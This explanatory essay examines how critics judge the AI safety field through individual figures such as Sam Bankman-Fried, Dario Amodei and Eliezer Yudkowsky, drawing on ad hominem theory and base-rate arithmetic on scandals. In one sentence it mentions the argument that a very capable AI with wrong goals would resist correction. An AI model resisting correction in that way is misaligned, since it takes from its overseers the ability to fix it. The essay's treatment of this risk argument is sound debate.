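# How critics use individual figures and scandals to judge AI safety

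## The people, groups and terms involved

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the public dispute over it is about the people in the field who think AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Their critics have plenty of arguments about the technology, but many also judge the whole field by a single person or scandal.

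A short example is Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, a column published on 18 September 2026 on HotAir, a conservative American site. Strom starts with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Strom brings up his love life, then turns to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Strom ties Amodei and "just about everybody" in AI safety to effective altruism, the movement Bankman-Fried came from, and adds that Bankman-Fried led a funding round for Anthropic. Strom then describes the organizations that campaign for AI regulation as a "clan" with no real independence.

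Personalization means presenting a field, argument or policy through one person, so that a judgement of the person becomes a judgement of the field. The person or episode that stands for the field is its emblem. Strom's column goes through four steps:

1. The critic chooses a person. Out of everyone who has ever funded or worked on AI safety, Strom chose a convicted fraudster.
2. The critic picks out a discrediting fact. The fraud is one. The love life is another, and it has no bearing on AI at all.
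3. The critic treats the person as typical. Strom does this mostly by listing connections: shared money, shared friends, a shared movement.
4. The critic passes the verdict on to the field. Bankman-Fried lobbied for rules for his own industry, so when Amodei asks for AI rules, Strom sees the same manoeuvre.

The facts critics cite are often true. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and he invested in Anthropic. The weaker step is treating him as typical, because a funding round shows that two people did business but is little evidence that they share beliefs or a willingness to cheat. Strom's comparison of Bankman-Fried's and Amodei's lobbying is stronger, since readers can check whether Amodei's proposals would shut out competitors.

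Editors can take the same steps with a photograph. In December 2026 Fortune published *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026), in which an economist complains that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. The magazine filed it under "Anthropic" and illustrated it with a picture of Bankman-Fried, four years after FTX collapsed. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) shows the faces of Eliezer Yudkowsky, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom at the top, though the three belong to different institutions and disagree about many things.

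People who fear AI also benefit when debate focuses on individuals. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic, saying he feared that the AI companies were gambling with human survival, and more than a hundred million people read his announcement within a day. The press described him as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. The AI developer Goertzel (2026) disputes this in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, saying that Coxon had for years been a "doomer" (a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity) and that his effective altruist friends helped him time the exit. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of a sudden change of mind, but neither account is evidence about whether the companies are gambling with human survival.

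### How the groups relate

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. MacAskill became the movement's best-known thinker and an early mentor to Bankman-Fried. A second organization, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. It gives career advice and is named for the number of hours in a working life, which is about 80,000.

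Much of EA's work has nothing to do with computers. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who attended the movement's 2017 conference, cites an estimate that EA has saved about 340,000 lives through charities that hand out malaria nets, vitamin A and similar aid. Its members are still easy to caricature. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

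AI entered the movement largely through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large amount of ordinary charity. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, helped to found longtermism and brought the danger of superhuman AI to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the philosopher Émile Torres, once a longtermist and now a fierce critic, recalled in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

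The rationalist community grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, and around LessWrong, the internet forum he started in 2009. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Rationalists want to form true beliefs and act on them well, which doesn't require giving money away, but some are also effective altruists. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists. LessWrong has become a less common route into effective altruism (EA). In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, and by 2020 the share was 8.2%. These numbers are old and come from people who chose to answer, so they are only a rough guide.

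AI safety overlaps with both but is not the same as either. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity or how models break, and many newcomers join because they worry about AI, with no interest in EA. Olvera concludes that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, also treats it as distinct, and wants EA to take up questions that traditional AI safety neglects, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) But some of the separation is a change of label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A critic can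 fairly reply that people who drop the name keep the same friends and funders.

The worry also appears to extend beyond this community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample included AI safety researchers as well as academics and industry staff, so the figure doesn't represent the whole profession. The statement they agreed with is also much weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

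The movement's own leaders disagree on that last point. MacAskill found the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing, and Olvera describes those who put the odds of extinction above one half as a loud minority within AI safety. Olvera also suspects that some of them privately think the risk is smaller but express certainty to spur action. This is a guess about motives, based on conversations, and it deserves the same caution as a hostile critic's guess.

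OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ effective altruists who went there to make AI safe, while the companies compete to make it more powerful. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA has closer ties to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's forum, three of EA's largest funders were early investors in the company: Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The post also lists the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism as a member of the trust that has some control over Anthropic.

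Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, counts Amodei "among the very first EAs" and calls Anthropic basically an EA organization. Scribner reports that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. Both accounts can be accurate because EA has no membership roll, and Torres goes by history and connections while Scribner goes by what people call themselves.

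Critics often treat all of these groups as one. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, openly relabels the rationalist community "the EA formation". He has known many of its insiders for close to twenty years and uses the broader label knowingly. That label may be adequate for an argument about shared influence, but it makes the third step of personalization much easier, because any member of a single formation can be taken to represent all the others.

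### What the critics want

Some of the harshest critics are scholars of AI ethics, who study the harms AI systems already cause. They think talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the harms are "real and present" and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices. DAIR is the research institute of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of language models. Gebru and Torres have also traced the pursuit of AGI to seven ideologies, including EA and rationalism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the group, which is the subject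 of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue that doomers and AI enthusiasts are two sides of one coin, because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Their argument is about ideas and doesn't rely on individual figures. The same is true of *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to "longtermist abstractions" as a basis for policy. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) wants much the same thing, ordinary and rather boring regulation of the kind that governs drones, but argues for it by focusing on the people involved. The essay imagines a world that hands drone safety to "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial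 hair" who fear superintelligent dogs. The comparison raises a serious question about expertise, but describing the bloggers' appearance doesn't help to answer it.

A second camp wants less regulation, or none. In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration attacked EA by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could lose the United States its lead over China. Nolan and Forlini read the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Strom, who is also in this camp, calls the current alarm a mania and expects AI to change the world without destroying it.

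The remaining critics also fear AI, but think the movement no longer opposes it firmly enough. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, responded publicly with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. In a June 2025 entry in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she accused effective altruists of caring more about their place in a tech elite than about what happens to the world.

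These camps want incompatible things but cite the same few people. On the day Strom's column appeared, Torres published a 7,200-word attack on EA whose first example was also Bankman-Fried. Strom uses Bankman-Fried to argue that the fear of AI is a manipulation by people who want to control the industry. Torres, who has no sympathy for that industry, uses him as an example of what EA does with wealth and power, and warns that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions more.

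Critics treat Amodei the same way. Strom portrays him as seeking regulation for his own benefit. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru names him, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as leaders who exaggerate their systems' powers and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws don't apply to them. Both critics suspect that he wants rules that suit his company, but Strom would respond by dropping the AI safety agenda, while Gebru would hold the companies liable.

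Most of Yudkowsky's detractors see him as the field's extremist, the man who wants to shut down AI development. But Elmore, interviewed by Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, listed him among the people who have sold out the cause.

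## When one person is evidence about a whole field

Strom and Torres can draw opposite lessons from Bankman-Fried because his fraud alone proves nothing about AI safety. To judge the field by him, a critic needs two more premises. The first is that he is typical of AI safety or that AI safety is responsible for what he did. The second is that a field with such people in it deserves a certain verdict.

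Critics often leave readers to fill these in. They can also be vague about what they conclude. They may mean that the field's claims are false and AI isn't going to kill everyone. They may mean that its members are untrustworthy and their word should count for less. Or they may mean that these people should not hold power, for instance by writing laws or running AI companies.

A fact can support one of these conclusions and be irrelevant to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone rejects Thompson's proposal for the wetlands because police arrested her last year for hunting without a license. This is a mistake because a poacher may still have a good plan for the wetlands. But suppose Thompson reports that she counted 400 ducks there while alone. The arrest is then some reason to send a second person to count. If she applies to become the game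 warden, it may be reason enough to turn her down.

Different facts about people in AI safety bear on different questions. A fraud conviction bears heavily on whether someone should manage money, but not on what a superhuman AI would do. A financial stake can disqualify even an honest person from a position of power, just as judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own. A run of bad forecasts is a reason to give someone's next forecast less weight, but it doesn't show that they are dishonest. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, criticizes Yudkowsky's forecasting record. It argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident in a "fast take-off", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities in a short time, because the arguments for it still had significant gaps. Since the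 post is about how far other people should defer to Yudkowsky, it is sensible to examine his record.

*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) makes a charge about private lives in its title and follows it with the line "These people shouldn't make policy." To connect the two, Gyges describes everyone else who works in AI safety as, in effect, a smokescreen for a core group around Yudkowsky. This makes it impossible to test whether the core group is typical. A researcher with no connection to Berkeley would normally be evidence that it isn't, but Gyges treats that researcher as part of the smokescreen.

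### When a personal attack is fair

An ad hominem argument attacks the person making a claim. Textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy, but many specialists now think that whether it is one depends on the case. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) describes the simplest form, which textbooks call "abusive", as rejecting a person's argument because that person has a bad character. Walton dislikes the word "abusive" because such arguments are often reasonable. For example, a lawyer who shows that a witness has lied before helps the court, because the court is relying on the witness's word.

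Walton offers three questions for judging an attack on someone's character: how strong the evidence for it is, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the critic wants us to reject the claim outright or only to give this person's support for it less weight. Strom's remarks about Bankman-Fried's love life fail the second test because they aren't relevant. Many other attacks would pass if the critics argued only for giving the person's support less weight.

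In what Walton calls the circumstantial form, a critic points to a clash between someone's words and deeds. A parent tells a child not to smoke, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child can reasonably suspect that the parent may not mean what she says, but is wrong to conclude that smoking is safe. The parent can also explain that she has tried to quit and that nicotine is addictive, which if anything strengthens her advice. AI companies whose leaders call AI a threat to humanity while building it are open to the same challenge. They might answer that less careful rivals would build it anyway, but the danger of the technology doesn't depend on whether that answer is good.

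The terminology is inconsistent, because the Stanford Encyclopedia uses "circumstantial" for a different charge, that a person holds a view out of self-interest. Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, treats bias as a separate type, which is clearer. The bias charge matters most for Amodei, whose company could gain from the rules he asks for.

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends charges of bias with a real case. At a public talk in 2005, the climate scientist Howard Barker showed a slide saying that people with a lot to lose from a policy change backed nearly all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, Barker replied that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that such remarks are typically warnings to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and Barker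 agreed that this was exactly his point. Hitchcock concludes that people who allege bias mean it as a warning, and that a warning is not a fallacy. Woods similarly argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that raising doubt about an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake as long as the doubt is provisional.

This is too generous to the critics. Barker's first answer was much stronger than a warning, and he settled on the mild version after Hitchcock suggested it. A reader of a hostile column about AI safety has no such correspondence with the columnist and may well come away with the strong version.

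Hitchcock gives a more useful example from 2006, when the actress Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt and an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper listing her convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock thinks the convictions were relevant because the press had reported only an appeal from Bardot, with no arguments, and her fame was the main reason anyone was paying attention. Critics can fairly examine a person's standing when the person offers nothing else, but if the person offers an argument, they should answer it.

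### Judging a belief by its origin

A related mistake, the genetic fallacy, is to judge a belief by its origin while ignoring the evidence for it. The usual example is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since confirmed the structure by experiment, so the dream no longer matters. Critics who trace the fear of AI to science fiction or to religious ideas about the end of the world are arguing from the origin of the belief, and they may be right about the history.

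Yudkowsky (2008) gives sensible rules for such cases in *The Genetic Fallacy*. The source of a claim is irrelevant when there is clear evidence, but otherwise people should pay attention to sources and distrust those with suspect motives who "cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". People who lose faith in a source should also go back over everything they learned from it, without assuming that all of it is false. Readers can check these rules without trusting Yudkowsky, which matters here because he is the person critics most often use to discredit AI safety.

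That is the point of an earlier essay. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener reasonably believes the geologist. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the cases, the geologist now has only a slight advantage. In symbols:

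P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once you know the argument for a claim, learning what an expert thinks doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. An expert's opinion is evidence that good arguments exist, and you don't need that evidence if you already have the arguments. Yudkowsky compares this to a slippery sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the sidewalk is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night.

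The equation describes an ideal case, and Yudkowsky admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire. A listener who can't follow the argument also has only the speaker to go by. One reader commented on the essay that full technical cases rarely reach an audience able to follow them, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them.

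Personal facts therefore matter most when an audience has to rely on testimony it cannot check, as it does in much of the AI debate. Few people can check what a researcher says about an unreleased model or about what colleagues believe in private, although anyone can look for holes in the argument that a very capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction.

### How much one fraudster proves

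Even a relevant fact about a person may reveal very little about their group. In the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford's probabilistic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, an argument's strength depends on how well the evidence separates one hypothesis from its rivals. Arguments of the same type can therefore be strong or weak, and this is certainly true of arguments that judge a group by one bad member.

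Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of an ordinary group are fraudsters, compared with 3 in 1,000 members of a fraud-prone group. A randomly chosen member is then three times as likely to be a fraudster if the group is fraud-prone. Someone who began at even odds on which kind of group it was, and then learned that one randomly chosen member was a fraudster, should now be 75% sure that the group is fraud-prone.

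Critics search the whole group, or rely on newspapers to do so, until they find a fraudster, rather than picking a member at random. An ordinary group of 10,000 has a 99.995% chance of containing at least one fraudster, and a fraud-prone group of the same size has an even higher chance. Finding one therefore favors the fraud-prone hypothesis by only about 1.00005 to one, so someone who began at even odds should barely change their view.

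The same arithmetic gives very different answers as the details change:

| What turns up | Chance if the group is ordinary | Chance if it is prone to fraud | Odds favoring "prone to fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member drawn at random is a fraudster | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 to 1 |
| A search of 10,000 finds at least 1 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1.00005 to 1 |
| A search of 10,000 finds at least 5 | 97% | almost 100% | 1.03 to 1 |
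| A search of 10,000 finds at least 20 | 0.3% | 98% | about 280 to 1 |
| A search of 1,000 finds at least 1 | 63% | 95% | 1.5 to 1 |
| A search of 10 leaders finds at least 1 | 1% | 3% | 3 to 1 |

In a group this size, five scandals are hardly better evidence than one, although most readers would see them as a pattern. Twenty would be much stronger evidence. A list of scandals can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, and readers can't tell which unless they know how many people the critic searched and how many scandals a comparable group would have.

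The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this point in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). The essay opens with many true stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery, harassed colleagues or hired a hitman, until the reader begins to suspect the whole profession. Alexander then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random, after one yelled at him. He calls this the "Chinese robber fallacy", a name he credits to Alyssa Vance. China has over a billion people, so even if only one in a thousand is a robber, someone who dislikes the Chinese can produce a million true examples. Alexander also cites a 2015 poll in which 58% of likely American voters believed that there was a "war on police", although that year was on course to be one of the safest since 1887 by the number of officers shot dead.

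AI safety has far fewer people than China, so one bad example is stronger evidence about the group. But even among 1,000 people, one fraudster is weak evidence, as the table shows. Critics also get to decide who belongs. Someone who counts every effective altruist and every LessWrong reader as part of AI safety has many more people to search, and will find more bad examples even if none of these groups is worse than average. Critics can also look beyond fraud to abuse, cults, drugs and embarrassing old emails, and almost any community has some of these. Searching a field for its most foolish statement, or "weak man", has the same flaw.

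The calculation changes when the person was a leader. A group has few leaders, so a critic who examines all of them hasn't searched very far. With ten leaders who are no more or less honest than other members, finding a fraudster among them favors the fraud-prone hypothesis by almost three to one, nearly as much as a random draw. (If positions of power attract fraudsters everywhere, the fair comparison is with leaders elsewhere.)

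A bad leader is also evidence about the people who put him there. Suppose that careful groups catch nine in ten fraudsters before they reach the top, and careless groups catch none. A fraudster is then ten times as likely to reach the top of a careless group, so finding one there is evidence of carelessness, even if the rank and file are as honest as anyone. The strength of this evidence depends on what others could have known, since some frauds would fool a careful group too, and on which way the money went. Accepting someone's money is a smaller decision than choosing to fund him, though a group can still get it wrong. The most damaging case is a group that protected a wrongdoer, because then several people knew something and acted badly. The critic can judge the protectors by what they did, without arguing that the wrongdoer was typical.

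### Duncan's reference check

Eight days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, the software engineer Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that to judge how serious the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it". The essay describes a ceremony about the possible end of humanity, which nearly five hundred people, some of them employees of AI organizations, held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. There was a choir, the lights went out one by one, and the organizer's voice broke as he told the room he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan then traces connections from the ceremony to a Harry Potter fan fiction that drew in recruits, workshops that former participants call coercive, a splinter sect whose members have links to six deaths, and a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy.

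Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Outsiders can't check that directly, so it is fair to ask about him and his colleagues, and Duncan reports some facts that help. Coxon gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested, so a stunt would have cost him money. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed within hours that people there do believe it, and he put the odds at more than one in ten within a decade. The ceremony in Berkeley may look strange, but it also supports Coxon, because people who grieve over extinction among friends are probably not faking it for customers.

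The ceremony shows that the belief comes with friendship, ritual and a sense of purpose, and people may hold on to a belief for such things after the evidence has turned against it. That is a good reason not to be impressed by how many people in one social circle share it. But it doesn't show that the belief is false, just as Kekulé's dream of a snake biting its tail doesn't show that he was wrong about benzene's ring structure.

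Many readers told Duncan that the essay was one long ad hominem. Duncan (2026) answered in October, in *Who Owns the Machines?*, by separating two claims. The first is that these people should be trusted to keep AI safe. Duncan calls questions about their past conduct a reference check, which anyone who asks for a position of trust can expect. The second is that AI will very likely kill everyone. Duncan argues against that claim on its merits, putting it in the same class as a planet-killing asteroid, and dismisses estimates like Hubinger's as "vibes with a percent sign" because there is no track record of similar cases to base them on.

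This is the right division, and it improves on Duncan's September proposal to judge the warning itself by the people behind it. But the complaint about numbers also applies to his own view that extinction is too improbable to build policy around, since he has no track record of similar cases either.

The reference check turns up at least one serious item. The rationalist community's main training organization admitted that it had lent legitimacy to a man who faced credible allegations of abusing two former partners, and that it had failed to respond adequately. This admission concerns how the people in charge behaved. Duncan concludes that "they" have failed to build safeguards in their own living rooms and now want to write them for everyone else. But the people who ran that organization may not be the people who now propose AI laws. Duncan would have to show how far the two groups overlap,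 and that this community handles complaints worse than universities or churches do.

The anti-democratic blogger is weaker evidence. Favoring autocracy would be an excellent reason to keep someone away from power. But by Duncan's own account, the blogger's ideas came to fruition in the vice president's office, and officials of that same administration attacked effective altruism by name.

Duncan also calculates how closely connected engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area are. Someone who works with 150 people at a time and changes jobs every few years will have about 600 colleagues in a decade. If each of them has 600 more, that makes 360,000, or roughly every engineer in the region. Duncan infers that "independent" oversight from such a pool is independent in name only. But the calculation applies to any engineer who has worked there for ten years, including the field's critics, so it isn't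 evidence about AI safety in particular. Duncan's example of a safety researcher who is sleeping with someone at the outside evaluator is much better, because that particular tie could corrupt a particular judgement.

A proper reference check would also count successes. When Duncan moved to the Bay Area, just before the pandemic, the best language model he could try wrote a few coherent sentences before it stopped making sense, and people who expected AI to become enormously powerful sounded like cranks. He says that the technology got better and "made them look prescient", and on that point they were. But Duncan is right that foreseeing a powerful technology is different from foreseeing what it will do. Many people in 1995 knew that the internet would be huge, but some of them wrongly expected it to bring a golden age of democratic debate.

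Defenders of AI safety also examine their opponents' records. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promises to address the psychologist's arguments first and then move on to "directly impugning your honor", but he mixes the two almost at once. Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can simply keep rising. Alexander replies partly with studies of animals and AI models in which different mental abilities rise together, and partly with Pinker's old forecasts, such as a 2022 guess that bigger language models would still fail at simple sums, which GPT-4 soon proved wrong. Those forecasts are a reason to trust Pinker's next one less, but they count against his theory only if the theory implied them, and the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky's early forecasts.

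Four questions will sort out most arguments of this kind, whichever side makes them:

1. Is the fact true? An allegation, an arrest and a conviction are different things, and hostile retellings tend to blur them.
2. Is the person representative or powerful? A typical member reveals something about the character of a group. A powerful one may have changed what the group did, even if nobody else in it was like him. A person who is neither, and has only some tie to the field, leaves the critic with guilt by association.
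3. Does the fact bear on the conclusion? Dishonesty is relevant to testimony and to power, and a conflict of interest can rule out an honest person. Neither can show that AI is safe.
4. Would the conclusion survive without that person? If a law that Amodei supports would shut out Anthropic's competitors, it would do so no matter who had proposed it, and a critic can make the case without mentioning him.

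## Sam Bankman-Fried as a symbol of AI safety

Of the figures critics cite, Bankman-Fried is the hardest for defenders of AI safety to dismiss. He did commit a crime, he controlled a lot of money, and people had warned leaders of effective altruism (EA) about him years before FTX collapsed. But critics draw several conclusions from his case, and the facts support some much better than others.

### What he gave and what became of it

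Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he met William MacAskill. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill pitched him on "earning to give", or making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Bankman-Fried traded securities at Jane Street, worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2017 founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research. Two years later he founded the exchange FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion at its peak. Prominent effective altruists staffed his charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which gave the movement's causes more than $160 million in less than nine months of 2022.

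The New York Times reported a larger figure for AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, summarizing the report in December 2022, said FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that, about 94%, was the investment in Anthropic, which was a purchase of shares rather than a gift. The remaining $30 million or so averages about $430,000 for each of the other groups. Cornell University got $1.5 million and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, got $1.25 million. By comparison, Táíwò and Stein report that Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of AI risk in 2021 alone. By these figures, Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's biggest early backer but not the main donor to AI safety.

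The Anthropic deal dates from October 2021, when the company had about 40 employees and no product. 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, traces the payment to Alameda and puts the stake at 13.56%. Jaan Tallinn had led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round that May. The second round, which a post in Strom's column dates to 2022, raised $580 million, so Bankman-Fried supplied about 71% of the money from the two rounds.

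In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange couldn't pay. About $8 billion was missing. John J. Ray III, the executive who took over, wrote in a bankruptcy filing that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. The Future Fund's team resigned. People at some of the groups it had funded said anonymously that they feared having to return the money, because a bankruptcy court can reclaim payments to repay creditors. The administrators didn't need to reclaim the money invested in Anthropic, because they already owned a stake in the company that they could sell.

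The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, in two batches, for about $1.34 billion, some $800 million more than FTX had paid. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) lists Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi among the buyers, but it wrongly credits Jane Street with the whole $1.34 billion, which was the total from all the buyers. At the prices Anthropic proposed before its stock market listing in November 2026, the same shares would have been worth over $30 billion. *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a much larger figure because it does not account for the shares that Anthropic later issued to other investors.

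The proceeds helped repay FTX's customers, whose approved claims have on average received 105% of their value, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the administrators valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held cryptocurrency missed the later rise in prices. Bankman-Fried has argued that he could have repaid everyone in full. The appeals court found that this didn't matter given the "robust" evidence of his role in the fraud, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reported.

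That ruling, on 12 June 2026, upheld his conviction on seven counts, the 25-year sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that prosecutors should not have told the jury about customers' losses and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and the court does not appear to have acted yet. Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent and calls FTX's collapse "a run on the bank". The conviction stands for now, so critics are entitled to call him a fraudster.

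### How he became the emblem

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of EA as Bankman-Fried rose and fell. They had no earlier impression of it to weigh against him. At first the commentary was mostly about charity and billionaires, but less than three weeks after the bankruptcy filing, Gebru (2022) turned to AI in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She observed that EA was under scrutiny because of the crypto scandal, but that much less had been written about its hold on AI research. The rest of the essay is about that hold, and Bankman-Fried appears mainly as one of several rich funders.

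Someone reposted the essay on the EA Forum and proposed a database of misinformation about EA in major news outlets. Another user thought this would waste people's time and remind outsiders of Scientology. In the best reply, a user granted that Gebru's research makes a good case about the harm AI already does, but denied that investors' interests had captured AI safety. The user thought the way to prove her wrong was to work on the problems she raises, such as propaganda, exploited labor and the concentration of power.

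A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only weeks before, and journalists who blamed EA for the turmoil had a ready comparison. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, began with two startups, each founded by a man named Sam, that had imploded in successive Novembers, and then admitted that the parallel was "just a funny coincidence". In the Wall Street Journal, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, described the movement as a source of division across the AI companies. Spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) was harsher. It compared effective altruists to QAnon and held that nobody would have heard of them without billionaires like Bankman-Fried. (The same article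 has the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky marrying "Daniel Amodei". His wife is Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president.)

Apart from their ties to effective altruism, the FTX scandal and the firing at OpenAI have almost nothing in common. FTX lost billions of dollars of its customers' money, while OpenAI's board fired an executive who then got his job back.

It is less clear how widely the public made the connection. During an argument on the EA Forum about how much harm FTX had done, one user searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" and reported that all five top results mentioned FTX, including Gebru's essay. Another user searched Twitter for the movement's name and found no mention of FTX until the 36th post, but when the first user searched Twitter, three of the top ten posts mentioned it. These samples are far too small to show what the public thought.

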